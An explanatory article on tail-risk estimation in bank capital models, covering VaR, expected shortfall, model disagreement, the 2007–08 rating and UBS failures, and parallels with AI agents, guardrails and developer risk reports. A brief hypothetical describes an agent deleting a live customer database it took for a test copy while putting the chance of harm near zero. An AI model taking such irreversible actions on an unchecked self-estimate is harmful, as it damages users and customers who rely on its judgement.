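# When an AI agent's estimates of its own tail risk are wrong: lessons from bank risk models

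## Tail risk, model risk and self-estimated risk

Tail risk is the risk from rare outcomes that are far worse than the usual ones. The name comes from the thin ends, or tails, of a probability distribution's graph, where the rare outcomes lie. A company that insures houses against earthquakes faces tail risk because a single earthquake can cost it more than all the premiums it has collected over the years.

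Limiting such a risk requires an estimate of it, and the party that takes the risk is often best placed to make one. A self-estimate is the probability of failure or harm that an agent or organisation assigns to its own conduct. Since the late 1990s regulators have let large banks use their own statistical models to work out how much capital they need (capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything). Many of those models failed in 2007 and 2008. Artificial intelligence (AI) agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks with many steps, now also make self-estimates, as do the companies that build them.

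### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Suppose a bank holds $100 million in shares and bonds, and its analysts can list 1,000 equally likely results for tomorrow. In 990 of them the portfolio makes money or loses at most $2 million. In the other ten it loses $2.1 million, $2.2 million and so on, up to $3 million. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a given small probability over a given period. Here the one-day VaR at the 99% level is $2 million, because ten of the 1,000 results, or 1%, are worse. If L is the loss, this VaR is the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 0.01.

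We can call this portfolio A. Portfolio B has the same 1,000 results, except that its worst loss is $50 million instead of $3 million, perhaps because the bank has sold a contract that pays out in a crash. The two portfolios have the same VaR, but B has a higher expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the cases beyond the chosen VaR level, or E[L | L > VaR].

| | 99% VaR | Expected shortfall | Worst loss |
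|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio A | $2 million | $2.55 million | $3 million |
| Portfolio B | $2 million | $7.25 million | $50 million |

VaR marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that point could be. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the standards that bank supervisors from the main financial centres have agreed on, uses the usual wording and describes VaR as a measure of the "worst expected loss" at a given confidence level. A reader could easily mistake that for a maximum loss. But over a year of 250 trading days, a bank with a perfectly correct 99% VaR should expect larger losses on two or three days.

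VaR can also rank portfolios in the wrong order. In *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk under Market Stress*, Yamai and Yoshiba, two economists at the Bank of Japan, compare a portfolio that has a VaR of 10 million but can lose 1 trillion with one that has a VaR of 15 million and can lose at most 16 million. Expected shortfall does better because it includes the losses beyond VaR, but it is still an average, which can obscure a ruinous loss among milder ones. Yamai and Yoshiba show this with two other portfolios, one that can lose at most half its value and one that can lose three quarters. At the 99% level, both VaR and expected shortfall are higher for the first.

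Another weakness of VaR is that a combined portfolio's VaR can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. According to GlobalCapital's *Beyond VaR & Expected Shortfall*, this can't happen with expected shortfall, which is subadditive. Suppose two unrelated bonds each have a 0.7% chance of losing $10 million and are otherwise safe. Each has a 99% VaR of zero, because its chance of any loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one of them fails is about 1.4%, so the pair has a 99% VaR of $10 million, a risk that a supervisor who checked each bond's VaR separately would miss.

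The Basel Committee has since moved to expected shortfall. Its current standard, *Internal models approach*, requires a bank that uses its own model to calculate expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, with the model calibrated to a period of market stress.

### Exceptions, calibration and model risk

An exception is an outcome worse than the risk estimate. If portfolio A loses $2.4 million on a day when the bank's stated VaR was $2 million, the bank records an exception. A correct 99% VaR should produce two or three exceptions a year, so one is no sign of error, but fifteen would be strong evidence that the bank is underestimating its risk.

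Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A 99% VaR is well calibrated if losses exceed it on about 1% of days. People have long disputed what such probabilities are. Holton (2002) points out in *History of Value-at-Risk* that if they only express the beliefs of whoever built the model, it makes no sense to speak of a VaR figure's accuracy. Calibration still gives a way to judge many forecasts together, though nobody can mark a single 1% forecast right or wrong. A forecaster who gives an event a 1% chance on a thousand occasions and sees it happen forty times has a poor record, whatever the forecasts were meant to express.

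Good calibration at one level leaves a lot unchecked. Banks holding portfolio A and portfolio B would record exceptions equally often. The loss that distinguishes the two portfolios occurs on one day in 1,000, or about once in four years of trading.

Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. This definition follows the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance to banks. A manager who reads portfolio B's correctly calculated VaR of $2 million as the most the bank can lose is seriously misusing the model. The model itself can also be wrong, as in a 1997 exercise that Holton describes. The researchers Marshall and Siegel gave software vendors the same portfolios and market data, and asked them to apply the same published VaR method. The answers should have been identical, but the standard deviation across vendors was 1% of the median answer for simple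 currency contracts and 21% for interest rate swaps, which are harder to value.

### How banks came to set capital from their own models

The US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced an early measure of this kind in 1980, when it based its capital requirements for securities firms on past price movements. It wanted the capital to cover, with 95% confidence, the losses that might arise in the 30 days it could take to wind up a failing firm. Holton calls this a rudimentary VaR measure. The commission chose the percentages, and all firms had to apply them.

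J.P. Morgan, then one of the largest US banks, developed a firm-wide VaR system in the late 1980s. Banks needed such a system because their trading desks measured risk in units that couldn't be added together, such as one desk's sensitivity to the oil price and another's to the yen. Each J.P. Morgan trading unit reported by e-mail every day how sensitive its positions were to several hundred market prices and rates. The system combined these sensitivities with past volatilities and correlations into a single figure. From 1990, VaR figures went into a report for the daily 4:15 pm treasury meeting in New York, and from there to the chairman, Dennis Weatherstone.

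Other firms were doing similar work. In July 1993 the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers, officials and academics, recommended that derivatives dealers assess their market risk with VaR and with stress tests, which calculate the loss in a specified severe scenario. Of 80 dealers that answered a survey for the group that year, 30% already used VaR to support their trading limits. Meanwhile, J.P. Morgan's clients had seen a demonstration of its system and asked to buy it. The bank instead gave the method away, releasing it as RiskMetrics in October 1994. MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001) describes RiskMetrics as a fifty-page technical document with free data on roughly twenty markets. Holton judges that it was not a technical breakthrough and that it mattered because of the publicity.

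In April 1993, the Basel Committee proposed that all banks use one standard formula for the capital they hold against market losses. Banks objected that the formula gave too little credit for diversification, did not fit their own systems and gave them no reason to improve those systems. The committee largely accepted the argument. The guiding principle of its paper *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995) is to preserve banks' incentive to measure their risks as accurately as possible and to keep upgrading their models. A crude formula would have made a bank with a good model calculate its risks twice and base its capital on the less accurate figure. The committee also saw a danger that a bank whose model set its capital might come to prefer less rigorous assumptions.

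Before deciding, the committee ran a test in the second half of 1994 in which fifteen banks used their models to estimate the ten-day VaR, at the 99% level, of the same portfolio of about 350 positions. The raw answers were "quite disparate". After the committee had allowed for misunderstandings about the portfolio and different treatments of options, slightly more than half of the answers were reasonably close together, but considerable spread remained. Some banks had used a few months of past prices and others several years. The committee still found the results reassuring enough to go ahead, which was a generous reading. The test was also limited, because it compared the models with one another and with the committee's sense of a reasonable figure, but not with actual losses.

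The Basel Committee issued the rule in January 1996. According to its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), a bank could use its own model if it met certain standards, including a 99% confidence level, a ten-day holding period and at least a year of past data. The bank's capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the preceding sixty business days. Some banks argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The committee kept it, citing, among other reasons, that markets had more extreme movements than the models assumed and that volatilities can change abruptly.

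Suppose that portfolios A and B have each had a one-day VaR of $2 million for sixty days. The committee let banks convert a one-day figure to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which gives $6.3 million. The formula triples that, so the charge is $19 million for both portfolios. This would cover portfolio A's worst day six times over, but portfolio B's worst day would exceed it by $31 million.

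In the United States, the option became a requirement for any bank with significant exposure to market risk. *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996), the final rule in the Federal Register, required these banks to measure that risk with their own VaR models. The Basel amendment took effect in 1998, and that autumn a financial crisis brought extreme price movements. A committee of central bankers later interviewed market participants, and Yamai and Yoshiba report that a large majority called VaR models "useless" for measuring and monitoring market risk during the crisis.

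### Self-estimates in AI

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". In the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), the agencies said that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. For now, the guidance does not cover a bank's reliance on an agent's estimate of its own errors. Four kinds of self-estimate are in use, and they differ in who produces the number, what it is used to decide and who bears the consequences if it is wrong.

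An AI agent can estimate its own chance of failing a task. For example, an agent asked to move a company's customer records to a new database might put the chance of losing data at 2%. The same model that will do the work produces this estimate, usually as text. The user, or a program acting for the user, then decides whether to let the agent go ahead, call in a person or drop the task. If the agent goes ahead and the true chance is 20%, the company and its customers bear the extra risk.

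A guardrail is a component that estimates the risk of each proposed action or answer and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. It is often a separate model, but it belongs to the same system and frequently comes from the same developer, so the system is still estimating the risk of its own conduct. Nobody reviews most of these decisions before they take effect. If the score is too high, the guardrail may block a harmless action the user wanted, but if it is too low, the action can hurt people who never dealt with the system. Scoring each action separately also creates the problem of the two bonds. If a guardrail passes every action with less than a 1% chance of harm, and an agent takes 200 independent actions with a 0.5% chance each, the chance that at least one does harm is 63%.

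A statistical forecast based on evaluation results is the closest equivalent to a bank's VaR. The developer's researchers, or outside evaluators given access by the developer, run a model on a large set of test cases and use the failures they see to estimate how often it will fail in use. The forecast helps the developer decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. It has to cover far more requests than the tests did. A model that fails once in a million requests has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, but it will fail about a hundred times over 100 million requests. Users and third parties bear most of the loss from those failures.

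The developer's risk report has the widest scope. It is a published assessment of how likely the company's models are to cause serious harm, based on evaluations, incidents and a good deal of expert judgement. Its conclusion is often a word such as "low", where a bank would have to give a figure. The developer uses the report to decide whether its own safety policy permits a release, and governments and customers may rely on it too. A developer whose report is wrong can lose customers and face lawsuits. But the public would bear most of the damage from the gravest harms, and no rule like that of 1996 makes the developer set aside money in proportion to its estimate.

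The argument for relying on a bank's or an AI developer's estimate of its own tail risk is that it has inside knowledge. A bank knows its positions better than any supervisor does, and a developer knows how it trained its model and what went wrong in testing. But both also benefit from a low estimate. Under the 1996 formula, every dollar that a bank cut from its average ten-day VaR could free three dollars of capital, and a developer with a low estimate can release its model sooner. Tail events are rare, so outcomes correct any resulting bias slowly.

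When an AI agent estimates its own chance of failure, a single error can affect both its actions and its estimate. For example, an agent might mistake the live customer database for a test copy. That mistake may lead it both to delete the database and to put the chance of harm close to zero. Banks mostly do not have this problem, because a bank's risk model is separate from its trading portfolio, and a mistake in one need not come with a mistake in the other.

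## How a tail estimate is computed and where it goes wrong

Banks have three standard ways to compute VaR. They can fit a normal distribution to past returns, replay the past returns, or fit a curve to the largest losses only. (A return is a holding's daily gain or loss as a percentage of its value.) Large losses are scarce in any price history, so each method needs an assumption to fill in the tail. The further into the tail the estimate lies, the more it depends on that assumption.

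### From past prices to VaR

The normal distribution is the bell curve. To use it, an analyst needs the portfolio's value, V, and the standard deviation of its daily returns, σ, which measures how widely they vary. Traders call σ volatility. Analysts usually treat the average daily return as zero because it is much smaller than σ. A normally distributed return falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average 1% of the time, so the 99% VaR is 2.33 × σ × V. For $1,000 of shares with a daily standard deviation of 1%, that is about $23.

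Volatility changes over time, so much of the work goes into estimating σ. The simplest method gives equal weight to every day in a window of, say, 1,000 trading days. J.P. Morgan preferred an exponentially weighted moving average, which adds 94% of the previous estimate of σ² to 6% of the latest squared return, so a day's influence halves about every eleven trading days. GARCH models are similar, but the analyst fits the weights to the data. With any of these methods, most of the days used to estimate σ are ordinary, and the bell shape alone determines how likely a terrible day is.

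Historical simulation uses past market moves directly instead of fitting a curve to them. The analyst works out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 1,000 trading days, sorts the results and takes the tenth worst as the 99% VaR. The average of the ten worst is the expected shortfall. Any crash in the window enters the results at its full size. But the analyst has to assume that tomorrow will resemble one of those 1,000 days, which rules out a loss larger than the worst of them. A one-year window has only two or three days in its worst 1%.

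With so few observations, chance alone can move the estimate a good deal. *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2017) found that risk forecasts from small samples are extremely uncertain, and that expected shortfall is less accurate than VaR. In *Implementing Risk Forecasts* (Danielsson, 2025), historical simulation on four years of daily US share returns gave a 99% confidence interval for VaR of 0.74 to 1.35 times its expected value. Twenty years of returns narrowed the interval only to 0.84 to 1.20.

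Extreme value theory is the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. One of its results concerns distributions with heavy tails, which asset returns have. Far enough out, such a tail follows a power law, whatever shape the middle has:

P(L > x) ≈ A × x^(−α)

Here A is a constant, and α is the tail index, which is lower for heavier tails. An analyst who relies on this result can ignore the ordinary days. Suppose the portfolio lost 2% or more on the 50 worst of 1,000 days. The analyst estimates α from the spread of those 50 losses above 2%, and the VaR for a probability p is then 2% × (0.05/p)^(1/α).

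If α is 3, the 99% VaR is 3.4% of the portfolio, and the loss expected once in 10,000 days is 16%. If α is 4, they are 3.0% and 9.5%. An error in α that barely changes the 99% VaR can therefore greatly change the estimate of a rarer loss, and the analyst has only fifty days of data from which to estimate α. The method uses the relevant part of the data and allows for losses larger than any on record, which is why AI researchers have borrowed it to forecast rare failures of language models. But it works only if the power law continues past the worst loss so far.

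### Close at 99%, far apart beyond it

The Student-t distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails. A parameter called the degrees of freedom sets how heavy they are, and as that number grows, the curve approaches the normal. The table compares a normal distribution with a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom. The unscaled Student-t has a variance of 2, so its values are divided by √2 to give both curves the same variance. Losses are in standard deviations.

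| | Normal | Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| 97.5% VaR | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 99% VaR | 2.33 | 2.65 |
| 99.9% VaR | 3.09 | 5.07 |
| Chance of a loss beyond 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 950 |

Suppose a bank uses the normal curve when its returns follow the Student-t. Analysts who check the model at the 95% level will find it slightly too cautious, and at 97.5% they will find nothing wrong. At 99%, losses will exceed VaR on 1.5% of days instead of 1%, or about four times a year instead of two or three, which a supervisor could put down to bad luck. But further out than people test, the model is wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. The bank will expect a loss beyond 5 standard deviations once in 14,000 years, and it will suffer one about every four years.

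Danielsson (2008) points out in *Blame the Models* that a fitted risk model will produce a loss for any probability, however few data there are at that level. He had seen supervisors require banks to calculate the annual loss to expect once in a thousand years. No bank has the data to estimate such a figure or to check it afterwards, and he concludes that it is meaningless. That goes a little far, since the figure still reflects the bank's positions and can be used to rank portfolios. But the probability attached to the loss depends almost entirely on the curve the analyst chose.

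On 15 January 2015 the Swiss National Bank announced that it would no longer hold the exchange rate at 1.20 francs to the euro. The franc rose by 16% that day, as Danielsson (2015) describes in *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*. He had fitted standard models to the previous 1,000 days of exchange rates, and he later listed how often each model implied a rise of 15.5%. Extreme value theory implied one every 109 years, a GARCH model with Student-t tails one every 14 million years, and a normal curve with equally weighted days one every 2.7 × 10^217 years. The two normal models that weighted recent days most heavily implied that such a rise would never happen.

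None of these models took into account the central bank's policy, which had kept the exchange rate stable until the policy ended and the rate jumped as a result. After the announcement, some of them showed very high risk, although the bank had no second ceiling to remove. Even the reasonable-sounding estimate of 109 years came from fitting a curve to price movements that had little to do with the cause of the jump.

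### Disagreement among standard models

A bank can see how much its choice of method matters by running several methods on the same holding. In *Blame the Models*, Danielsson did this for $1,000 of IBM shares on 1 May 2008. He chose a large company with heavily traded shares because that is about the easiest case for a risk model. Five common methods, each run with one, four and ten years of data, gave 99% VaRs from $17.70 to $32.60. The length of the data window mattered as much as the method, since historical simulation gave $17.70 with four years of data and $29.90 with ten. He found no satisfactory way to pick the best figure.

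The spread hasn't gone away with newer data. In *Week 8* of his course notes, Danielsson (2026) does the same exercise for $1,000 of JPMorgan shares, with prices up to September 2025. Historical simulation gives a VaR of $45.61, a GARCH model $30.78 and an exponentially weighted moving average $23.72. All three calculations are correct, but historical simulation counts every day in a window of about four years equally, while the moving average gives most of its weight to the few weeks before the estimate.

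Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014) systematically studied such differences in *Model Risk of Risk Models*, using data on 439 large US financial companies and several share indices from the 1970s to 2012. For each day, they computed the 99% VaR with the six methods they judged most common in the industry: historical simulation, an equally weighted and an exponentially weighted moving average, GARCH with normal and with Student-t tails, and extreme value theory. They then divided the highest of the six estimates by the lowest to get a "risk ratio", which would be close to 1 if the methods agreed.

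For the S&P 500 index of large US companies, the ratio averaged 1.76 over the whole period. It stayed low in recessions without a financial crisis. On the worst day of the 2001 recession, for example, it was 2.02. But it reached 9.52 in the stock market crash of 1987 and 6.74 in the recession that began in December 2007. For the insurer AIG, which the US government rescued in 2008, the highest ratio in that recession was 13.89.

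Those crisis figures are peaks, so comparing them with the average exaggerates the contrast. So the researchers also built 1,000 random portfolios of the hundred biggest financial companies and compared the average ratio during each episode with the average over the preceding twelve months. The ratio was higher in every episode except the 1990 recession, and the difference was statistically significant for 1987, 1998 and 2008.

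Models disagree more when prices start to swing, partly because those that weight recent days heavily respond at once, while historical simulation responds slowly. Danielsson and colleagues add that banks adopted these models because they performed well in normal times. A model that disagreed sharply with the others in a quiet market would have had trouble gaining acceptance, so agreement in quiet markets is partly a result of selection. They also point out that a typical rich country has a financial crisis about once in 43 years, so the data behind a crisis estimate come almost entirely from years without one. Danielsson had already made a similar argument in *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2000), that prices depend on how people in the market behave, so statistics from stable periods give little guidance to a crisis.

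The ratio measures how much the models disagree, not how wrong they are. Nobody can observe the true VaR, and six models can agree on a wrong figure. They mostly agreed on JPMorgan shares before the 2008 crisis. A high ratio is more informative, because it means at least some of the estimates are badly wrong. The ratio was 8.85 just before the franc's jump, although the market was calm. The six VaRs ranged from 1.6 to 14 on a holding of 1,000. Someone holding euros against francs would then have lost more than 130, so even a bank that always used the highest estimate would have been far from prepared.

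### The chance that the argument is wrong

When a bank reports a loss of 25 standard deviations, as Goldman Sachs did in 2007, the sensible conclusion is that its model was wrong. The economist John Kay argues in *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models* (2015) that extreme outcomes come much more often from "off-model" events, which the model leaves out, than from events to which it assigns a tiny probability.

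Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to include this in the estimate. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument behind the risk estimate is sound. An expert who calculates a risk can give only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is P(X):

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

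Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a reader gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, the reader still thinks the catastrophe unlikely, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the reader's estimate, while the possibility of a sound one adds about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated risk.

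Nearly all of that total comes from the second term. If the experts refined their calculation and cut the stated risk to one in a trillion, the total would still be one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a real example. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, was below 10^−40. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is so much larger that a judge or regulator learns little from the exponent.

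When a model estimates a moderate probability, the true risk could just as well be lower as higher. The normal curve in the table, for example, overstated the 95% VaR. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. Ord and colleagues also allow for doubt about their own reasoning. Even if there were a 90% chance that it failed and that readers should accept the report's stated risk, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, a hundred times that risk.

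Finding values for the two extra numbers is harder. To estimate P(not A), the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues look at how often scientific work turns out to be wrong. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so this is a lower bound. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. The researchers judge from this that an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation is not unreasonable.

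Errors in biomedical papers and drug charts are only a rough guide to how often risk models are wrong. A bank could get a closer comparison by counting how many of its own past models it later had to correct. It could also check the argument behind an estimate in parts, as Ord and colleagues recommend, asking whether the theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate given the theory, and whether the calculation is correct. In a VaR estimate, the theory might be that future returns will come from the same distribution as past ones, the model might be the normal curve, and the bank's program would do the calculation.

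Each part has failed in serious work. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

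Long arguments are especially prone to error. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a US accelerator, used about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. It did have a flaw, which nobody noticed for the accelerator's first five years. It took the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Two other researchers then corrected for this and found an even lower risk, less than 1 in a trillion per year.

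As that case shows, an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X|not A) is difficult to set. It is roughly the probability that a person would give the catastrophe without having seen the argument. Sometimes there is a record of similar events, but more often there is only expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using that judgement, arguing that a decision-maker who can't avoid a choice has nothing better. The result is very sensitive to it. In the one-in-a-billion example, raising P(X|not A) from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 raises the total risk from one in a million to one in 10,000.

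It can be easier to work backwards from the risk people would accept. Ord and colleagues do this for the Large Hadron Collider, where the worst case was the death of all 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, P(X|not A) × P(not A) must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality were flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. This limit isn't an estimate of P(X|not A), but people who want to go ahead have to defend the claim that the probability is below it.

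A second argument helps if it can hold when the first one fails. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. The standard VaR models aren't independent in this way, because analysts fit all of them to the same price history. If that history contains no crisis, the models can all be wrong at the same time.

For an AI agent that estimates its own risk, P(X|not A) can be close to 1, because the mistake that makes the estimate wrong can also cause the harm. Suppose the agent with the customer database estimates a one-in-a-million chance that deleting the "test copy" will do harm, but there is a 1% chance that the database is the live one. Deleting the live database would almost certainly do harm, so the overall risk is about 1%, or 10,000 times the agent's estimate.

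## How bank and rating models failed in 2007 and 2008

In the years before 2007, banks turned hundreds of billions of dollars of subprime mortgages (home loans to Americans with weak credit records) into bonds that most investors considered almost risk-free. When US house prices fell, many borrowers stopped paying and the bonds lost much of their value. Rating agencies had graded these bonds with their own models, and banks had relied on the grades to estimate their own tail risk, so errors in the ratings carried over into the banks' estimates.

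### AAA bonds from risky loans

Rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch grade bonds by how likely they are to default, or miss a promised payment. Fitch estimates that 0.19% of company bonds with the top grade, AAA, default within ten years. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports that fewer than 1% of company bonds earned an AAA grade, compared with about 60% of the bonds that banks made by repackaging other debts.

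A bank makes such a bond by pooling many loans and selling claims on the pool, called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. Coval and colleagues start with a pool of two bonds that each pay $1 and have a 10% chance of default. The junior tranche takes the first $1 of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults. The senior tranche fails only if both default. If the two bonds are independent, the senior tranche has a 10% × 10%, or 1%, chance of failing. If they always default together, that chance is 10%, and the senior tranche is no safer than either bond.

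Waldmann's *Find the Mistake* discusses a larger example from Robert Pozen's *Too Big to Save*. A pool holds 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the tenth tranche pays out unless ten or more mortgages default. If the defaults are independent, the tenth tranche fails 2.8% of the time. A bank can then buy the tenth tranches of 100 such pools, combine them into a second pool and divide it the same way. Under the same assumption, the tenth tranche of the second pool fails about once in 1,800 times.

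Now suppose each mortgage really has a 6% chance of default. A lender with a few mortgages would hardly notice the difference, but the tenth tranche of the second pool now fails a quarter of the time. An error in the correlation also does great damage. Suppose the 5% average is right, but the chance of default is 20% in a recession, which happens one time in ten, and 3.3% otherwise. In a recession, the tenth tranche of nearly every first pool fails at once, so the second round of pooling gives almost no extra protection.

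| Chance of default on each mortgage | Tenth tranche of one pool fails | Tenth tranche of the second pool fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, independent | 2.8% | 0.05% |
| 6%, independent | 7.8% | 25% |
| 5% on average, 20% in a recession | 10% | 10% |

The agencies needed a way to put correlation into their calculations, and they used the Gaussian copula, which a paper by David Li had made popular in credit markets in 2000. In its simplest form, the analyst gives each loan a score:

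X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M stands for the state of the economy and is the same for every loan, while Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loan defaults if X falls below a threshold, which is −1.645 for a 5% chance of default. The correlation ρ sets how much the economy matters. If ρ is 0, borrowers default independently. If ρ is 0.2, a loan with a 5% chance of default overall has a 3.3% chance when M is 0 and a 20% chance when M is −2. The analyst has to supply the default probability and ρ, and the normal curve determines how often the economy does very badly in the model.

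Coval and colleagues ran a simplified version of this model on 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default within five years, and the correlation within each pool was 0.2. Doubling the chance of default cut the expected payout of the pools' senior tranches by only 0.01%. They then pooled the middle tranches of all 40 and divided them again, as banks often did with mortgage bonds. The middle tranche of this new pool earned an AAA rating. When they raised the chance of default from 5% to 7.5%, its rating fell to the BBB range, near the bottom of investment grade. Raising the chance to 10% halved its expected payout. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 instead cut its expected payout by a quarter.

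A bond that holds such a pool of debts is called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). Moody's figures show that the share of CDOs made from other repackaged debts rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006, so a growing share of the market had this fragile structure. The agencies had little evidence for their inputs because large-scale subprime lending was recent and few borrowers had defaulted while house prices were rising. Many pools also contained loans from the same regions and years, which made the borrowers more likely to get into trouble together.

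In March 2007 an analyst at First Pacific Advisors, an investment firm, asked Fitch what its mortgage model depended on. Fitch's staff cited borrowers' credit scores and the assumption that house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. They said that if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for long, the model would break down completely and the damage might reach bonds rated AA or AAA. Fitch's staff knew the model relied on rising prices, but a rating has no place to state that assumption.

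In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of its AAA tranches of CDOs backed by mortgages and similar loans. Of 30 such AAA tranches that the investment bank Merrill Lynch sold that year, 27 had fallen to "junk" by mid-2008. A downgrade is a new forecast, not a default, but it can be compared with the old one. Fitch estimates that even the best junk bonds have a 10% chance of defaulting within ten years, more than fifty times the figure for AAA bonds.

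Even a correct default probability would have left out the economic conditions in which defaults occur. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2007) call many of these securities "economic catastrophe bonds" because they default only when the economy is in severe trouble. A company's bond may default because of one bad product, but a senior tranche defaults when thousands of households can't pay, which is also when a bank's other assets are losing value.

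### The $50 billion that UBS's VaR left out

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, made CDOs from mortgage bonds and sold most of the tranches to investors. It kept many of the "super senior" ones, which ranked above even the other AAA tranches, because they paid too little interest to attract buyers. It held about $50 billion of them when the crisis began. By mid-2008, UBS had cut the recorded value of its mortgage-related securities by about $42.8 billion, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008). The super senior tranches accounted for $21.7 billion of that.

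UBS treated these tranches as "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to its VaR. They therefore did not appear in key internal risk reports, and they required very little capital. Under this treatment, $50 billion of tranches added no more to VaR than $5 billion. The bank kept adding to its holdings in the second quarter of 2007, when some competitors had been cutting back for months. Most of its businesses had no limit on the size of such a position.

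UBS based this treatment on the AAA rating, assuming that an AAA tranche would behave like an AAA corporate or government bond. But losses can quickly wipe out the lower tranches of a CDO and then reach the senior one. The bank's internal auditors had mentioned this in a risk committee meeting after an in-house hedge fund, Dillon Read Capital Management, lost money on mortgages. The committee asked for an analysis of whether the investment bank had similar positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

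Senior managers also saw the bank's mortgage positions only net of hedges, which are contracts meant to offset a loss. The totals left out any position the bank considered hedged, but some hedges covered only losses up to the first 2% to 4% of a position's value. Suppose the bank held a $100 million tranche with a hedge for the first 3%. Its managers would see a position of zero, but if the tranche lost 30%, the hedge would pay $3 million and the bank would lose $27 million.

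For other tranches, UBS had bought protection from specialist bond insurers. These insurers had guaranteed many similar securities, so a fall in CDO values made them more likely to fail just when UBS needed them to pay. UBS did not allow for this danger, known as wrong-way risk. It had also assumed that it could sell its AAA securities within a month at an acceptable price. Some of these securities were in its liquidity reserve, the assets a bank holds to raise cash in an emergency, and UBS had to write down that reserve by $1.99 billion.

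Historical simulation could not have corrected these assumptions. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk* on the bank's own investigation, notes that UBS's VaR and stress tests used data from five years of fairly steady growth. The supervisor found that all of the bank's risk measures shared the same optimistic assumptions about AAA securities. UBS's own mortgage researchers had published warnings about subprime loans, but even they did not expect AAA securities to be affected.

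### From too few exceptions to too many

UBS lost more than its 99% VaR on 16 days in the third quarter of 2007. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* reports that these exceptions were the bank's first since 1998. A correct VaR would have been exceeded about twenty times in the years between. The table gives full-year counts. Those for UBS come from the bank's *Registration Document* (2009), and the others come from *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (2015), which the risk software company Northstar Risk compiled from banks' filings.

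| Bank | VaR level | Expected per year | Exceptions in 2007 | Exceptions in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 2 to 3 | 29 | 50 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 2 to 3 | 9 | 25 |
| Bank of America | 99% | 2 to 3 | 14 | 2 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 2 to 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 13 | 27 | no figure |
| Morgan Stanley | 95% | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 13 | 4 | no figure |

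At the start of 2008, UBS moved its super senior tranches and other hard-to-sell mortgage positions out of the VaR that it compared with its trading results, so its 50 exceptions that year came from the rest of its trading. UBS blamed extreme market movements and hedges that stopped moving in line with the positions they were meant to protect. It also conceded that a model with a five-year window responds slowly when markets become more volatile.

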